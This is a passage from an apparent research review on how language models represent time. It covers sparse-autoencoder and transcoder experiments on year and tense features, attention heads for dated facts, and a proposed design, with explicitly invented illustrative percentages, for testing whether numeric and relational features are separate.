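Answers were scored by F1, which is 1 if an answer has the same words as the reference answer and 0 if it shares none. For dated questions about 2020, suppressing the 31 generic features reduced F1 from 0.908 to 0.381, while suppressing 31 random features reduced it to 0.736. The results for 2021 to 2024 show the same pattern. The exact values are uncertain, because an appendix gives 0.324 instead of 0.381 for the 2020 result.

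The model's preference between answers also reversed. Before the intervention, the probability of the relative answer minus that of the dated answer was −0.052. It rose to 0.035 with the generic features suppressed and stayed at −0.048 with the random ones suppressed. Govindan and colleagues describe this as a shift from dated to relative answers. However, both answers became less likely. The relative answer's probability fell by 0.064 and the dated answer's by 0.151. F1 also ended up below the 0.514 that the model scores when the question says "recently". The intervention therefore shifted probability from both answers to other answers, rather than making the model treat a dated question as a relative one.

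The comparison with random features supports the claim that the generic features matter for using the year. But intervening on random features also reduced F1 by 0.17, so a substantial part of the drop may come from the strength of the intervention. Govindan and colleagues got a clearer result from a milder intervention, in which they suppressed only the five generic features that contributed most. F1 for 2020 was then 0.562, and the two answers became almost equally likely. The labels of three top contributors mention years. Moving the date to the end of the question hardly changed the result for the full set of features, so the effect doesn't depend on the date coming first.

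Suppressing some event and other single-year features in layers 12 and above had a similar effect with less damage. It reduced F1 for 2020 to 0.442 and also reversed the preference. Part of the influence of the year in the question may therefore pass through features whose labels are unrelated to dates.

### Amplifying the features of one year

Govindan and colleagues then tried to make the model answer a relative question as if it were about a particular year. They amplified the features for that year with $a$ = 1 and $m$ = 5, which turns an activation of 3 into 20. Amplifying the 2020 features raised F1 from 0.071 to 0.177, while stating the year in the question gave 0.351. Across the five years, amplification closed between 18% and 59% of the F1 gap between relative questions and questions that state the year.

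The paper suggests several reasons for the weak effect. The intervention spreads the year over almost every token, uses the same multiplier for every feature, and leaves out the attention heads that carry the year to where the model uses it. It also keeps "recently" in the question, so the model receives two conflicting indications of time. A follow-up experiment added event features for the desired year and subtracted those for other years, but this didn't help consistently. The experiments didn't include a search for a "recently" feature, so none of them removed one.

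### Llama and Qwen

The comparison with random features is much less favourable in the other two models. These are the results for 2020, with preference again measured as the probability of the relative answer minus that of the dated answer.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, no intervention | 0.908 | 0.896 | 0.988 |
| F1, generic features suppressed | 0.381 | 0.404 | 0.496 |
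| F1, random features suppressed | 0.736 | 0.475 | 0.003 |
| Preference, no intervention | −0.052 | −0.120 | −0.051 |
| Preference, generic features suppressed | 0.035 | −0.015 | −0.004 |
| Preference, random features suppressed | −0.048 | −0.036 | 0.003 |

In Qwen, changing random features damaged the answers nearly as much as changing the generic ones, and produced most of the same shift in preference. In Llama, it destroyed the model's answers almost completely. The Llama setting only reverses the sign of an activation, so inactive features stay at zero. The random features must therefore have been active and important for answering in general. A preference near zero also means little when F1 is 0.003, because the difference between two probabilities shrinks when both fall close to zero.

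Steering worked no better, changing F1 in Qwen by less than 0.03 in either direction and lowering it in Llama for all five years. Govindan and colleagues point out that the transcoders capture less of Qwen's computation than of Gemma's. They also suggest that Gemma builds up a date by adding features for the right period, whereas Qwen subtracts features for the wrong ones. The main evidence is that Qwen's strongest event features have negative weights and are most active on text that isn't tied to a period.

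Govindan and colleagues tested whether the generic features serve only time by suppressing them while the models solved school math word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Gemma's F1 rose from 0.262 to 0.307 and Llama's from 0.043 to 0.045, but Qwen's fell from 0.515 to 0.310. Qwen's score on commonsense questions also fell, from 0.572 to 0.457. Qwen's year features might represent numbers in general, or the intervention might damage the model. Llama's starting score was too low to show any loss. Only Gemma's results therefore give some evidence that the features are specific to years, and its starting score was also low.

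### What the labels cover

A feature labeled "coronavirus pandemic" that is active on the token "2020" might represent the date, with the pandemic as one sign of it. It might equally represent the pandemic, which the model associates with 2020 because the two appear together in text. Suppressing the feature could harm answers about 2020 in either case. An association with 2020 would not by itself place the feature in the order of years, such as one year before 2021.

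Govindan and colleagues tested such features on lists of people, places and events from 2015 to 2024, obtained from Google's Gemini 3. In Gemma-2-2B, the strongest event features were most active on items from one or two neighbouring years. This is good evidence that they respond to a period and not only to digits, but we would expect the same pattern from features for topics that were in the news at the time. They also rescaled each feature's activations so that its lowest year is 0 and its highest is 1, which makes a faint response look as pronounced as a strong one.

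The labels are automatic summaries of the text on which a feature is active, and some fit badly. One of Gemma's strongest markers of a year, in layer 14, is labeled as being about the stock market and economic indicators. Another feature is labeled as being about years and dates, but it is also active on "coronavirus" and "Edo period", the era of Japanese history that ended in 1868. Govindan and colleagues checked some of the features against new text but left the labels' general accuracy to later work.

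The categories come from the choice of questions as much as from the model. All the questions were about 2020 to 2024, so the years share their first three digits, and Gemma reads years digit by digit. A feature for "202" would appear in every graph and count as generic. Results from another set of questions, Taqa, suggest that the generic features are indeed partly specific to this period. Suppressing them moved the preference towards the relative answer by 0.07 to 0.11 for the years 2020 to 2022, but only by 0.05 for 2004 and 0.03 for 2015. It reversed the preference only for 2020 to 2022. (The Taqa results for Qwen are identical to Gemma's in every digit, so one set is probably a copying error.)

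Intersection can also leave out features that belong in the generic set. A general year feature is dropped if it is missing from even one graph, and absorption could keep it from firing whenever a more specific feature fires. The formula for $C_y$ also doesn't require a single-year feature to be absent from the graphs for other years, so the features in $C_{2020}$ are common to every question about 2020 but may not be specific to that year.

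It is also unclear whether an SAE would find the same categories. In a check on one question, about the winners of the German basketball league in 2022 and 2024, SAEs for Gemma had features that overlapped with the transcoder's in higher layers but lacked features in layers 4 to 7, where most of the generic features are.

### Attention heads and whole year vectors

Transcoders describe only the MLPs, and earlier work found that attention also matters for questions about a particular year. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compared the parts of a model that contribute to dated facts, such as who was president of South Korea in 2004, with those that contribute to facts that don't change. A few attention heads appeared in almost all the circuits for dated facts and in none of the circuits for unchanging facts. Setting the output of these heads to zero changed the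 models' average probability for the correct answer as follows.

| Model | Heads removed | Dated facts | Unchanging facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 2 | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 1 | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 1 | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% |

The damage is smaller than in the transcoder study but much more selective. Removing one or two of a model's hundreds of heads is also a milder intervention than reversing 31 features at almost every token. The models keep most of their ability to recall dated facts, so other parts must contribute to it.

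Park and colleagues also replaced "In 2004" with "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens". The same heads appeared in the circuits, though they contributed less and sometimes fell below the usual threshold. They didn't appear in circuits for facts with numbers but no dates, such as the number of sides of a triangle. Park and colleagues conclude that the heads encode time and not just numbers. The results suggest that the heads carry an anchor, however the prompt expresses it. But both forms of the date open the sentence and identify a year, so the test doesn't cover relations such as "before 2004".

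In another test, they took a head's output from prompts about 2009 and added it to a prompt that the model had answered wrongly. The model's answer for the Russian president changed from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, who held the office that year. One of the two heads identified in Llama-2 produced the most successful changes of this kind. The finding may not extend to newer models, however. Govindan and colleagues repeated the search for their transcoder study and found such heads in layers 0, 2 and 7 of Gemma-2-2B but none in Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.2-1B.

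One can also steer with a whole activation instead of selected features. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025), in *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*, ran a short text such as "2021" through Llama-2 models and saved the residual stream at one layer. They then added it to the same layer while the model read a question. In one version, they also subtracted the activation for the word "recent":

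$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + 4\,\mathbf{h}_{2021} - 2\,\mathbf{h}_{\text{recent}}$$

In one example, Llama-2-7B names Yoshihide Suga as the current prime minister of Japan, but with a vector for 2022 it correctly names his successor, Fumio Kishida. The method improved F1 by up to 10 percentage points over relative questions and by up to 5 over questions that state the year. Subtracting "recent" and applying smaller changes to several layers worked well together for the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models.

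The subtraction is one of the few interventions that treat a date and a relation as separate quantities. It suggests that "recent" shifts the answer in a direction that a year vector alone does not fully cancel. But both vectors are whole activations, so they also contain spelling, topic and everything else the model associates with these words. The results were better than in the transcoder study, which could mean that the year is spread over more than the 40 or so selected features. The two studies used different models and questions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

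### Steering tense

No published study appears to have used an SAE or a transcoder to compare numeric time features directly with relational ones. Interventions on relational features have each targeted a single relation, and the clearest example is tense.

*TenseLoC* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2025) studied past, present and future tense in Llama-3.1-8B. It used generated sentences in English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Hindi and Thai, in versions that differ only in tense, with and without adverbs such as "yesterday". Linear probes could decode the tense at every layer.

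To find where the model uses tense, the researchers gave it a complete sentence, followed by the same sentence cut off before its last verb. They added noise to the embeddings that carry the tense, then restored the original activations one layer at a time. Restoring the output of the attention heads around layer 16 helped most in recovering the correct verb. This may partly reflect copying, because the complete sentence already contains that verb. For example, after reading "Lily the cat relaxed on the mat and she ate an apple", the model could continue the cut-off version after "she" by copying "ate".

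Tumurchuluun and colleagues next looked for tense features in SAEs for layers 15 and 16. Public SAEs for this model were unsuitable because they reconstruct the activations poorly. Inserting them without changing any feature reduced accuracy on past-tense questions from 81% to 13%. The researchers therefore used SAEs they had trained on Wikipedia text in seven languages. Inserting these left accuracy at 81%. They looked for features whose directions resemble those of words such as "did", "does" and "will" and whose activations also help a probe identify the tense. They kept those that improved accuracy on a small set of practice questions.

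In the test, the model chooses a verb form. For example, it must complete "Yesterday, the dog ___ at the mailman" by answering A for "barks", B for "barked" or C for "will bark". The table shows the best result among the settings that amplify the target tense's features, with 500 English questions per tense.

| Target tense | No steering | Best steering | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 81% | 84% | layer 15, activations × 5 |
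| Present | 39% | 50% | layers 15 and 16, activations × 2 |
| Future | 76% | 85% | layer 15, activations × 5 |

The gain of up to 11 percentage points is thus for the present tense, where the model was barely better than guessing. Multiplying the same features by 5 in both layers lowered the score to 38%. Reducing the features to a tenth of their strength changed scores in English by at most 3 percentage points, which suggests that other features also carry tense.

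The model answers with a letter, not with "did" or "will", so the features do more than promote particular words. But each score covers only questions with the same correct tense, so a general bias towards past-tense options would raise the past-tense score even if the model understood the cue in the question, such as "yesterday", no better. Tumurchuluun and colleagues also tested the same English features in German. Doubling them in layer 16 raised accuracy on the present tense from 60% to 71%, and reducing them to a tenth raised it to 72%. If the features simply pushed the model towards the present tense, these changes should have had opposite effects.

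The English results are evidence that sparse features can affect part of the relational component. They don't rule out an effect on the numeric component, because none of the questions has a quantity as its answer, and "yesterday" itself combines an amount of one day with "before" and "now".

### Choosing a later year

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model should continue with a number above 32, so it has to use both the start year and the "greater-than" relation. They traced this behaviour to a small circuit in which the last MLPs raise the probability of years after the start year.

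Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applies a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features to the same task. Its researchers selected influential features from one prompt, about a war that began in 1711. They then varied the start year and calculated how much each feature supports each possible end year. For a feature $f$ with activation $a_f$, they added up the directions $\mathbf{d}_f^{(k)}$ that it writes to its own layer and all later ones, and took the inner product with the output vector $\mathbf{u}_t$ of year $t$:

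$$\text{attribution}(f, t) = \Big\langle a_f \sum_k \mathbf{d}_f^{(k)},\ \mathbf{u}_t \Big\rangle$$

A feature for "later than" should support 33 and above if the start year is 32, and 61 and above if it is 60. The neurons that Hanna and colleagues identified behave roughly like this, but several of the transcoder's most influential features do not. In ordinary text, one of these features fires on later years in lists of dates, including a date in Roman numerals. In the task, however, it mainly supports years above 60 whatever the start year, so it can support 62 as the end of a war that began in 90.

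Other features cover only a narrow range. One contributes only if the start year is between 6 and 14, and promotes end years from about 10 to 30. Another contributes only for 11. One feature promotes small numbers, which are often wrong, and another promotes even numbers after odd ones. In ordinary text, the even-number feature is active between contrasting words, as in "pros and cons". Many narrow features could together produce the comparison that no single one makes, much as Bhalla and colleagues' SAEs spread one concept over many features. Goodfire's researchers suggest that selecting features from several prompts might give a cleaner picture.

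Even a perfect greater-than feature might not represent a relation between times. One of the most influential features is also active before large prices, percentages and measurements, so it seems to compare numbers in general. The prompt also tests only one relation, because a war always ends after it begins. The study measured only how features contribute to the output and didn't suppress any of them, so it doesn't show what the model would do without them.

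### Modules for concepts and relations

The best existing design for testing both components together comes from a study of facts about countries and words. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) split questions such as "What is the capital of China?" into a concept (China) and a relation (capital of). They looked for a group of features for each part and tested whether the groups could be recombined.

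Deng and colleagues ran prompts through Gemma-2-2B with an SAE on the residual stream of every layer. From each layer, they took the five most active features at each token. They linked features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9, and removed features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text. The remaining connected groups, called modules, are candidates for the parts of the question. Because features can fire together without forming a structure, they suppressed each module and measured how much the model's output changed. Usually only two or three modules had much effect.

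They then suppressed the module for one part of the question and amplified a module for something else. When they suppressed the "China" and "capital" modules and amplified the "Nigeria" and "language" modules, the model answered "English" to a question about China's capital. The table shows how often such changes produced the intended answer.

| Task | New concept | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
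| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changes to verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For country facts, modules worked better than single features, which achieved 83%, 83% and 75%. The country modules were also fairly selective, as suppressing them left the model's answers about other countries correct. Verb modules were less selective, since suppressing them reduced accuracy on country facts from 100% to 73%. Deng and colleagues chose the modules partly by hand, using different rules for each task.

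One of the verb relations is the past tense. When the model had to give the past tense of one verb, amplifying another verb's module produced the second verb's past tense 61% of the time. But amplifying the past-tense module when the question asked for something else, such as a synonym, never produced a past tense. The researchers suspect that the model handles such a broad relation mainly through attention heads. Their filter may also have removed the relevant features, because a general past-tense feature could easily fire on more than 1% of tokens. The filter could also remove features for common words such as "before" and "after".

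Nobody has published a version of this experiment for time expressions, with separate modules for "three" and "before". Experiments on countries and words can't substitute for one, because a model can look up each combination of country and relation as a stored fact. Calendar questions usually require a calculation, so replacing the "before" module with an "after" module would have to make the model add three instead of subtracting it.

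## How to test whether numeric and relational features are separate

Existing experiments on time expressions either change a number while keeping the relation fixed, or change the relation in questions without quantities. To test whether numeric and relational features are separate, an experiment has to vary both the number and the relation. It could combine balanced prompts, interchange interventions on sparse features, and controls that researchers have already tried on other topics.

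### Balanced prompts

Take questions like "Friday is 9 October. What day and date is three days before Friday?" A researcher could cross five numbers (two to six), two units (days and weeks), two relations ("before" and "after") and seven weekdays as anchors, which gives 5 × 2 × 2 × 7 = 140 combinations. Each number then occurs equally often with "before" and "after", with each unit and with each anchor, so no part of the phrase predicts another. The numbers start at two because "one" would always come with a singular unit. These are eight of the combinations:

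| Friday, 9 October | before | after |
|---|---|---|
| two days | Wednesday, 7 October | Sunday, 11 October |
| three days | Tuesday, 6 October | Monday, 12 October |
| two weeks | Friday, 25 September | Friday, 23 October |
| three weeks | Friday, 18 September | Friday, 30 October |

The answer has to include the date because the weekday alone is ambiguous. Three days before Friday and four days after Friday are both Tuesdays, and shifting Friday by any whole number of weeks gives another Friday. The anchor's date should also vary between prompts so that "Friday" doesn't always mean the 9th.

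Researchers usually keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly. Models tend to be worse at subtraction than addition, so this filter may remove more "before" prompts than "after" prompts. To restore the balance, researchers would then have to drop some "after" prompts that have the same numbers, units and anchors as the removed "before" prompts.

Another set of texts uses the same words with other meanings and expresses the same meanings in other words.

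| Text | Feature for "three" | Feature for "earlier than" |
|---|---|---|
| three days before Friday | active | active |
| three days after Friday | active | inactive |
| three apples | active if it represents any three things | inactive |
| she appeared before the court | inactive | inactive |
| the day preceding Friday | inactive | active |
| 72 hours ahead of Friday | active only if it represents the length of time | active |

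A number feature may be active on "three apples" and still be separate from the feature for "before". But a relational feature that is active on "before the court", where "before" means "in front of", responds to the word rather than to an order in time.

Paraphrases matter because a feature can seem to represent a concept but depend on one wording. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature in Gemma-2-9B that detects mentions of living rooms in English with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the probability that the feature ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. When they translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. Another feature distinguished ChatGPT text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it was mainly active on punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts in that dataset ended in a full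 stop more often.

### Choosing the features

The researcher should choose features using some combinations of number and relation and test them on others. Suppose the selection data leave out every prompt that combines "three" with "before". Comparing "three days after" with "two days after" gives candidates for "three", because the relation is the same in both. Comparing "two days before" with "two days after" gives candidates for "before". The test uses "three days before". A merged "three … after" feature would look like a good "three" feature during selection, but it would be inactive in the test. Further rounds can leave out other combinations.

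The test should also use different wording from the examples used to find the features. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) tested their features on a new sentence template and new names, objects and places.

The candidates should be groups of features, since an SAE may use many features to cover a set of numbers or weekdays. In Llama-3.1-8B, a natural place to look is the last prompt token just before the layer 18 MLP, where Feucht and colleagues could change the starting point and the offset independently in forward questions.

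### Swapping one component at a time

Let $G$ be the group of number features, $\mathbf{x}$ the activation for "three days before Friday" and $\mathbf{x}_s$ the activation for a source prompt. The swap gives the number features their values from the source and leaves everything else as it was:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \sum_{i \in G}\big(f_i(\mathbf{x}_s) - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

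If the source is "two days before Friday", even a merged "three … before" feature would pass the test, because replacing it with a "two … before" feature also gives Wednesday. Makelov and colleagues describe an extreme case of this problem, a dictionary with one feature for every combination of attributes. With such a dictionary, one could make any edit by swapping one feature for another, even though no feature represents a single attribute, so they measure how much of the activation an edit replaces. A source that differs in every component exposes the problem more directly.

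One such source is "two days after Tuesday", with Tuesday on 20 October. If its number features carry only the number, swapping them in changes the answer from Tuesday, 6 October, to Wednesday, 7 October. If they also carry the relation, the answer becomes two days after Friday, which is Sunday, 11 October. If they carry the starting date as well, the answer becomes Thursday, 22 October. Swapping in the source's relation features instead should give three days after Friday, which is Monday, 12 October.

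The percentages in this table are invented. They illustrate what the test might show for three kinds of feature.

| Features swapped | Answer | Separate features | Merged feature | Template cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Wednesday (only the number changes) | 88% | 6% | 2% |
| Number | Sunday (both change) | 3% | 81% | 1% |
| Number | Tuesday (neither changes) | 5% | 8% | 94% |
| Number | any other answer | 4% | 5% | 3% |
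| Relation | Monday (only the relation changes) | 85% | 5% | 2% |
| Relation | Sunday (both change) | 4% | 82% | 1% |
| Relation | Tuesday (neither changes) | 6% | 9% | 95% |
| Relation | any other answer | 5% | 4% | 2% |

If the features are separate, each swap changes only its own component. A merged feature appears in both groups, so either swap changes both components. A template cue is a feature that is active on stock wording that often contains numbers and relations, like that of the invented police reports. Swapping it doesn't change the answer because the model doesn't use it to work out the date. But the answer could also stay the same because the features represent the number and the model has a second copy elsewhere. The control texts help to tell these cases apart, since a template cue should be inactive on paraphrases.

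### Scoring the swaps

The benchmark RAVEL scores such swaps for facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, define two measures. *Cause* is the share of swaps that change the intended attribute to its value in the source. *Iso*, short for isolation, is the share that leave other attributes unchanged. For example, a swap of the "continent" features from Tokyo to Paris should make the model place Paris in Asia, but people in Paris should still speak French. The overall score is the average:

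$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

The same measures apply to the number swaps in the invented table. For separate features, Cause is 88 + 3 = 91% and Iso is 88 + 5 = 93%, so the average is 92%. For the merged feature, Cause is 87% and Iso is 14%. For the template cue, Cause is 3% and Iso is 96%. The merged feature and the template cue both average about 50%, although the first fails on Iso and the second on Cause. A study of time features should therefore report Cause and Iso separately.

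Huang and colleagues compared several methods on Llama-2-7B. In the table below, one column gives scores for entities the method had not seen in training, and the other gives scores for new prompt wordings.

| Method | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| SAE features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Subspace from a linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5% | 57.3% |
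| DAS trained to leave other attributes unchanged | 60.1% | 65.6% |

A swap that does nothing would score about 50%, because it leaves every other attribute intact. The SAE features did no better than that. However, the SAE had only 16,384 features, and Huang and colleagues chose among them with a classifier rather than by their effects. *SAEBench* (2025), a later collection of SAE tests, instead trains a mask that selects which features to copy from the source. An SAE on Gemma-2-2B has since scored 0.72, but the two results can't be compared directly because both the model and the method changed.

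RAVEL includes some temporal attributes, such as birth years, time zones and the past tense of verbs. None of its tasks combines a quantity with "before" or "after".

### Supervised features and simple probes

A poor score for an SAE means little unless one knows what score is possible. Makelov and colleagues therefore build a second dictionary from labelled prompts and use it as a yardstick. Its feature for "three" would be the average activation over prompts with "three", minus the average over all prompts:

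$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{three}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x} \mid \text{number} = \text{three}] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}]$$

To change "three" to "two", one adds $\mathbf{u}_{\text{two}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{three}}$ to the activation.

This method needs the crossed design. Suppose activations are sums of a number vector and a relation vector, and "before" occurs in half of all prompts but in 80% of those with "three". The average for "three" would then include $0.3\,(\mathbf{u}_{\text{before}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{after}})$, so subtracting that average would also disturb the relation. For attributes that aren't independent, Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the vectors together by least squares.

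Supervised averages also allow a direct check on whether the model adds something for the combination:

$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x} \mid \text{three, before}] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}] - \mathbf{u}_{\text{three}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{before}}$$

If $\mathbf{r}$ is close to zero, the two components combine by addition. A large $\mathbf{r}$ means the activation contains something specific to the combination "three … before", as expected once the model has started to calculate the answer.

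Makelov and colleagues tested their method on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". The attributes were the two names and their order. Features that combined each name with its position gave almost the same reconstructions as separate features for names and order. The two sets of reconstructions shared over 90% of their variance, so the attributes' contributions seem to be additive in this task.

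They then edited the sentences by exchanging two SAE features. SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty did much worse than the supervised dictionary, but newer designs came close to it. Those SAEs were all trained on activations from the task's own sentences, and SAEs with the ordinary penalty did even worse when trained on general text. To test time features, a researcher might train one SAE on the crossed prompts and compare it with a public one.

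The same study includes a small experiment on Hanna and colleagues' greater-than task, in which GPT-2 small chooses the end year of a war. Swapping two SAE features in the outputs of seven attention heads reproduced the effect of a different start year on the next token 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an intervention. This is evidence that sparse features can carry the numeric component of a date, though the task always uses the same relation.

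A linear probe on the activations provides another comparison. If it can't distinguish "before" from "after", there is little reason to attribute a missing relational feature to the dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on SAE features with five conventional methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks. The SAE probes beat the best conventional method on only 2.2% of the tasks, and they often generalised worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. So an SAE is probably unnecessary if the goal is only to detect "before". It may help find components that nobody has labelled, and the swaps test whether those components are the right ones.

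### Random baselines

Any large change to an activation can make the model's answer wrong. As a control, the researcher should also swap random features from the same layer that are active about as often and as strongly as the chosen ones. The total change to the activation should have the same length in both cases. Without this matching, swapping random features can harm the answers more than swapping the chosen ones, as happened in Govindan and colleagues' experiments on Llama.

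A further control is to train an SAE on a language model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They had a language model describe what each feature responds to, then use that description to recognise the tokens that activated it. In many settings, especially with the larger Pythia models, the recognition scores were similar for trained and random weights.

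A random network still gives each token a consistent vector, so an SAE can find a feature for the token "before" in a model that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found that features in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while features in random models remained tied to one or a few. A feature that is active on "before", "preceding" and "ahead of" is therefore much better evidence of a learned relation than one that is active only on "before". A random model can't answer calendar questions, so it can serve as a control for when features are active but not for the swaps.

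For the swaps, one can keep the trained language model and make the SAE partly random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained some SAEs with encoder or decoder weights fixed at random values, and others whose decoder directions could move only a limited distance from random starting points. They compared these SAEs on RAVEL. The scores for one SAE design, with about 160 active features per token, were as follows:

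| SAE | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Decoder close to random | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.64 | 0.49 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that success on such edits isn't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. One of their restricted SAEs even had a feature for "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines".

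Two details weaken the conclusion somewhat. The "close to random" directions must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but this still allows a learned component up to 0.6 times as long as the whole direction. Doing nothing scores about 0.5, so the fully random decoder achieved little in layer 12, and no SAE achieved much in layer 19. Makelov and colleagues also found that an SAE with a fixed random decoder was much worse at editing names. Even so, a number or relation group should clearly outperform matching groups from all these baselines before anyone treats it as a discovery about the model.

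### Seeds, dictionary size and sparsity

Researchers usually match features by direction to check whether they recur in SAEs trained from different random starting points, or seeds. For example, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) pairs features one to one. Under its stricter criterion, a pair counts as shared only if the two features' encoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7 and their decoder directions do too.

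Whether a feature recurs across training seeds depends strongly on how many features are active per token. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, after training on a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable with 64 active features per token, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Using about 200 active features, the setting that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate reduces mixing, could therefore produce features that don't recur. Six statistics from a single training run predicted feature stability with an AUC of 0.869, so a researcher could screen candidates before training more SAEs.

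A feature that changes between seeds can still belong to a stable group. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) draws this distinction in its title, and the distinction fits Bhalla and colleagues' comparison of SAEs. The test should therefore repeat the swaps with the number and relation groups from several seeds, as well as check whether the same individual features reappear. It should also use several dictionary sizes, because hedging is worse in small dictionaries and absorption is worse in large ones. If the groups look separate at only one size or sparsity level, the separation may come from the SAE.

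### What the reconstruction leaves out

The swap formula above leaves the SAE's reconstruction error, $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, unchanged. If the error encodes part of the relation, swapping every "before" feature for an "after" feature still leaves some information about "before" in the activation.

Such gaps can be large even when the reconstruction looks good. In a test with 3,200 known directions, Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered directions were almost exclusively the most frequent ones, so an SAE's dictionary might include common number words and miss a rarer relation. The test's artificial variables occurred independently, unlike the parts of time expressions in real text.

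Makelov and colleagues check for missing information in two ways. They replace the activation with its reconstruction and see whether the model can still do the task. They also remove the reconstruction's specific contribution by replacing the activation with

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}] + (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

If the model still performs well, the error contains information that the task needs. SAEs trained on the task's sentences did well on both checks, but SAEs trained on general text did not.

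For time expressions, a test can combine the reconstruction from "three days before Friday" with the error from "three days after Friday". If the model's answer moves from Tuesday towards Monday, the error carries part of the relation. The reverse combination tests whether the reconstruction carries it. The same procedure works for numbers.

### What a negative result would mean

If swapping the SAE's number features also changes the relation, the supervised comparison helps locate the cause. If a subspace found by DAS, or the average vectors for "three" and "two", can change the number alone on held-out combinations, the model separates the components but the SAE's dictionary does not. The SAE's reconstruction error may contain the missing part, or the SAE may have merged the two variables, so the next step would be to try other seeds, sizes and sparsity levels.

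If the supervised methods also fail, the model itself may not separate the components at that point. In RAVEL, none of the five supervised methods could fully separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. The methods had different training objectives but failed on the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty lies in Llama-2-7B.

Even then, the conclusion would hold only for the layer and token tested. Huang and colleagues found that city attributes become easier to separate in later layers, with Iso for a city's country rising from 0.5 in layer 8 to 0.8 in layer 16. In calendar questions, numeric and relational features might instead become harder to separate near the end of the calculation, once the model has combined "three" and "before" into a single shift. The test should therefore start at the tokens "three" and "before" and follow both features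 through the layers.

The researcher also needs to check that the swap is in the right place. If copying the whole activation from "two days after Tuesday" doesn't change the answer, the model is using information from other tokens or has already worked out the date. A failed feature swap at that position would then not be evidence for or against separation.
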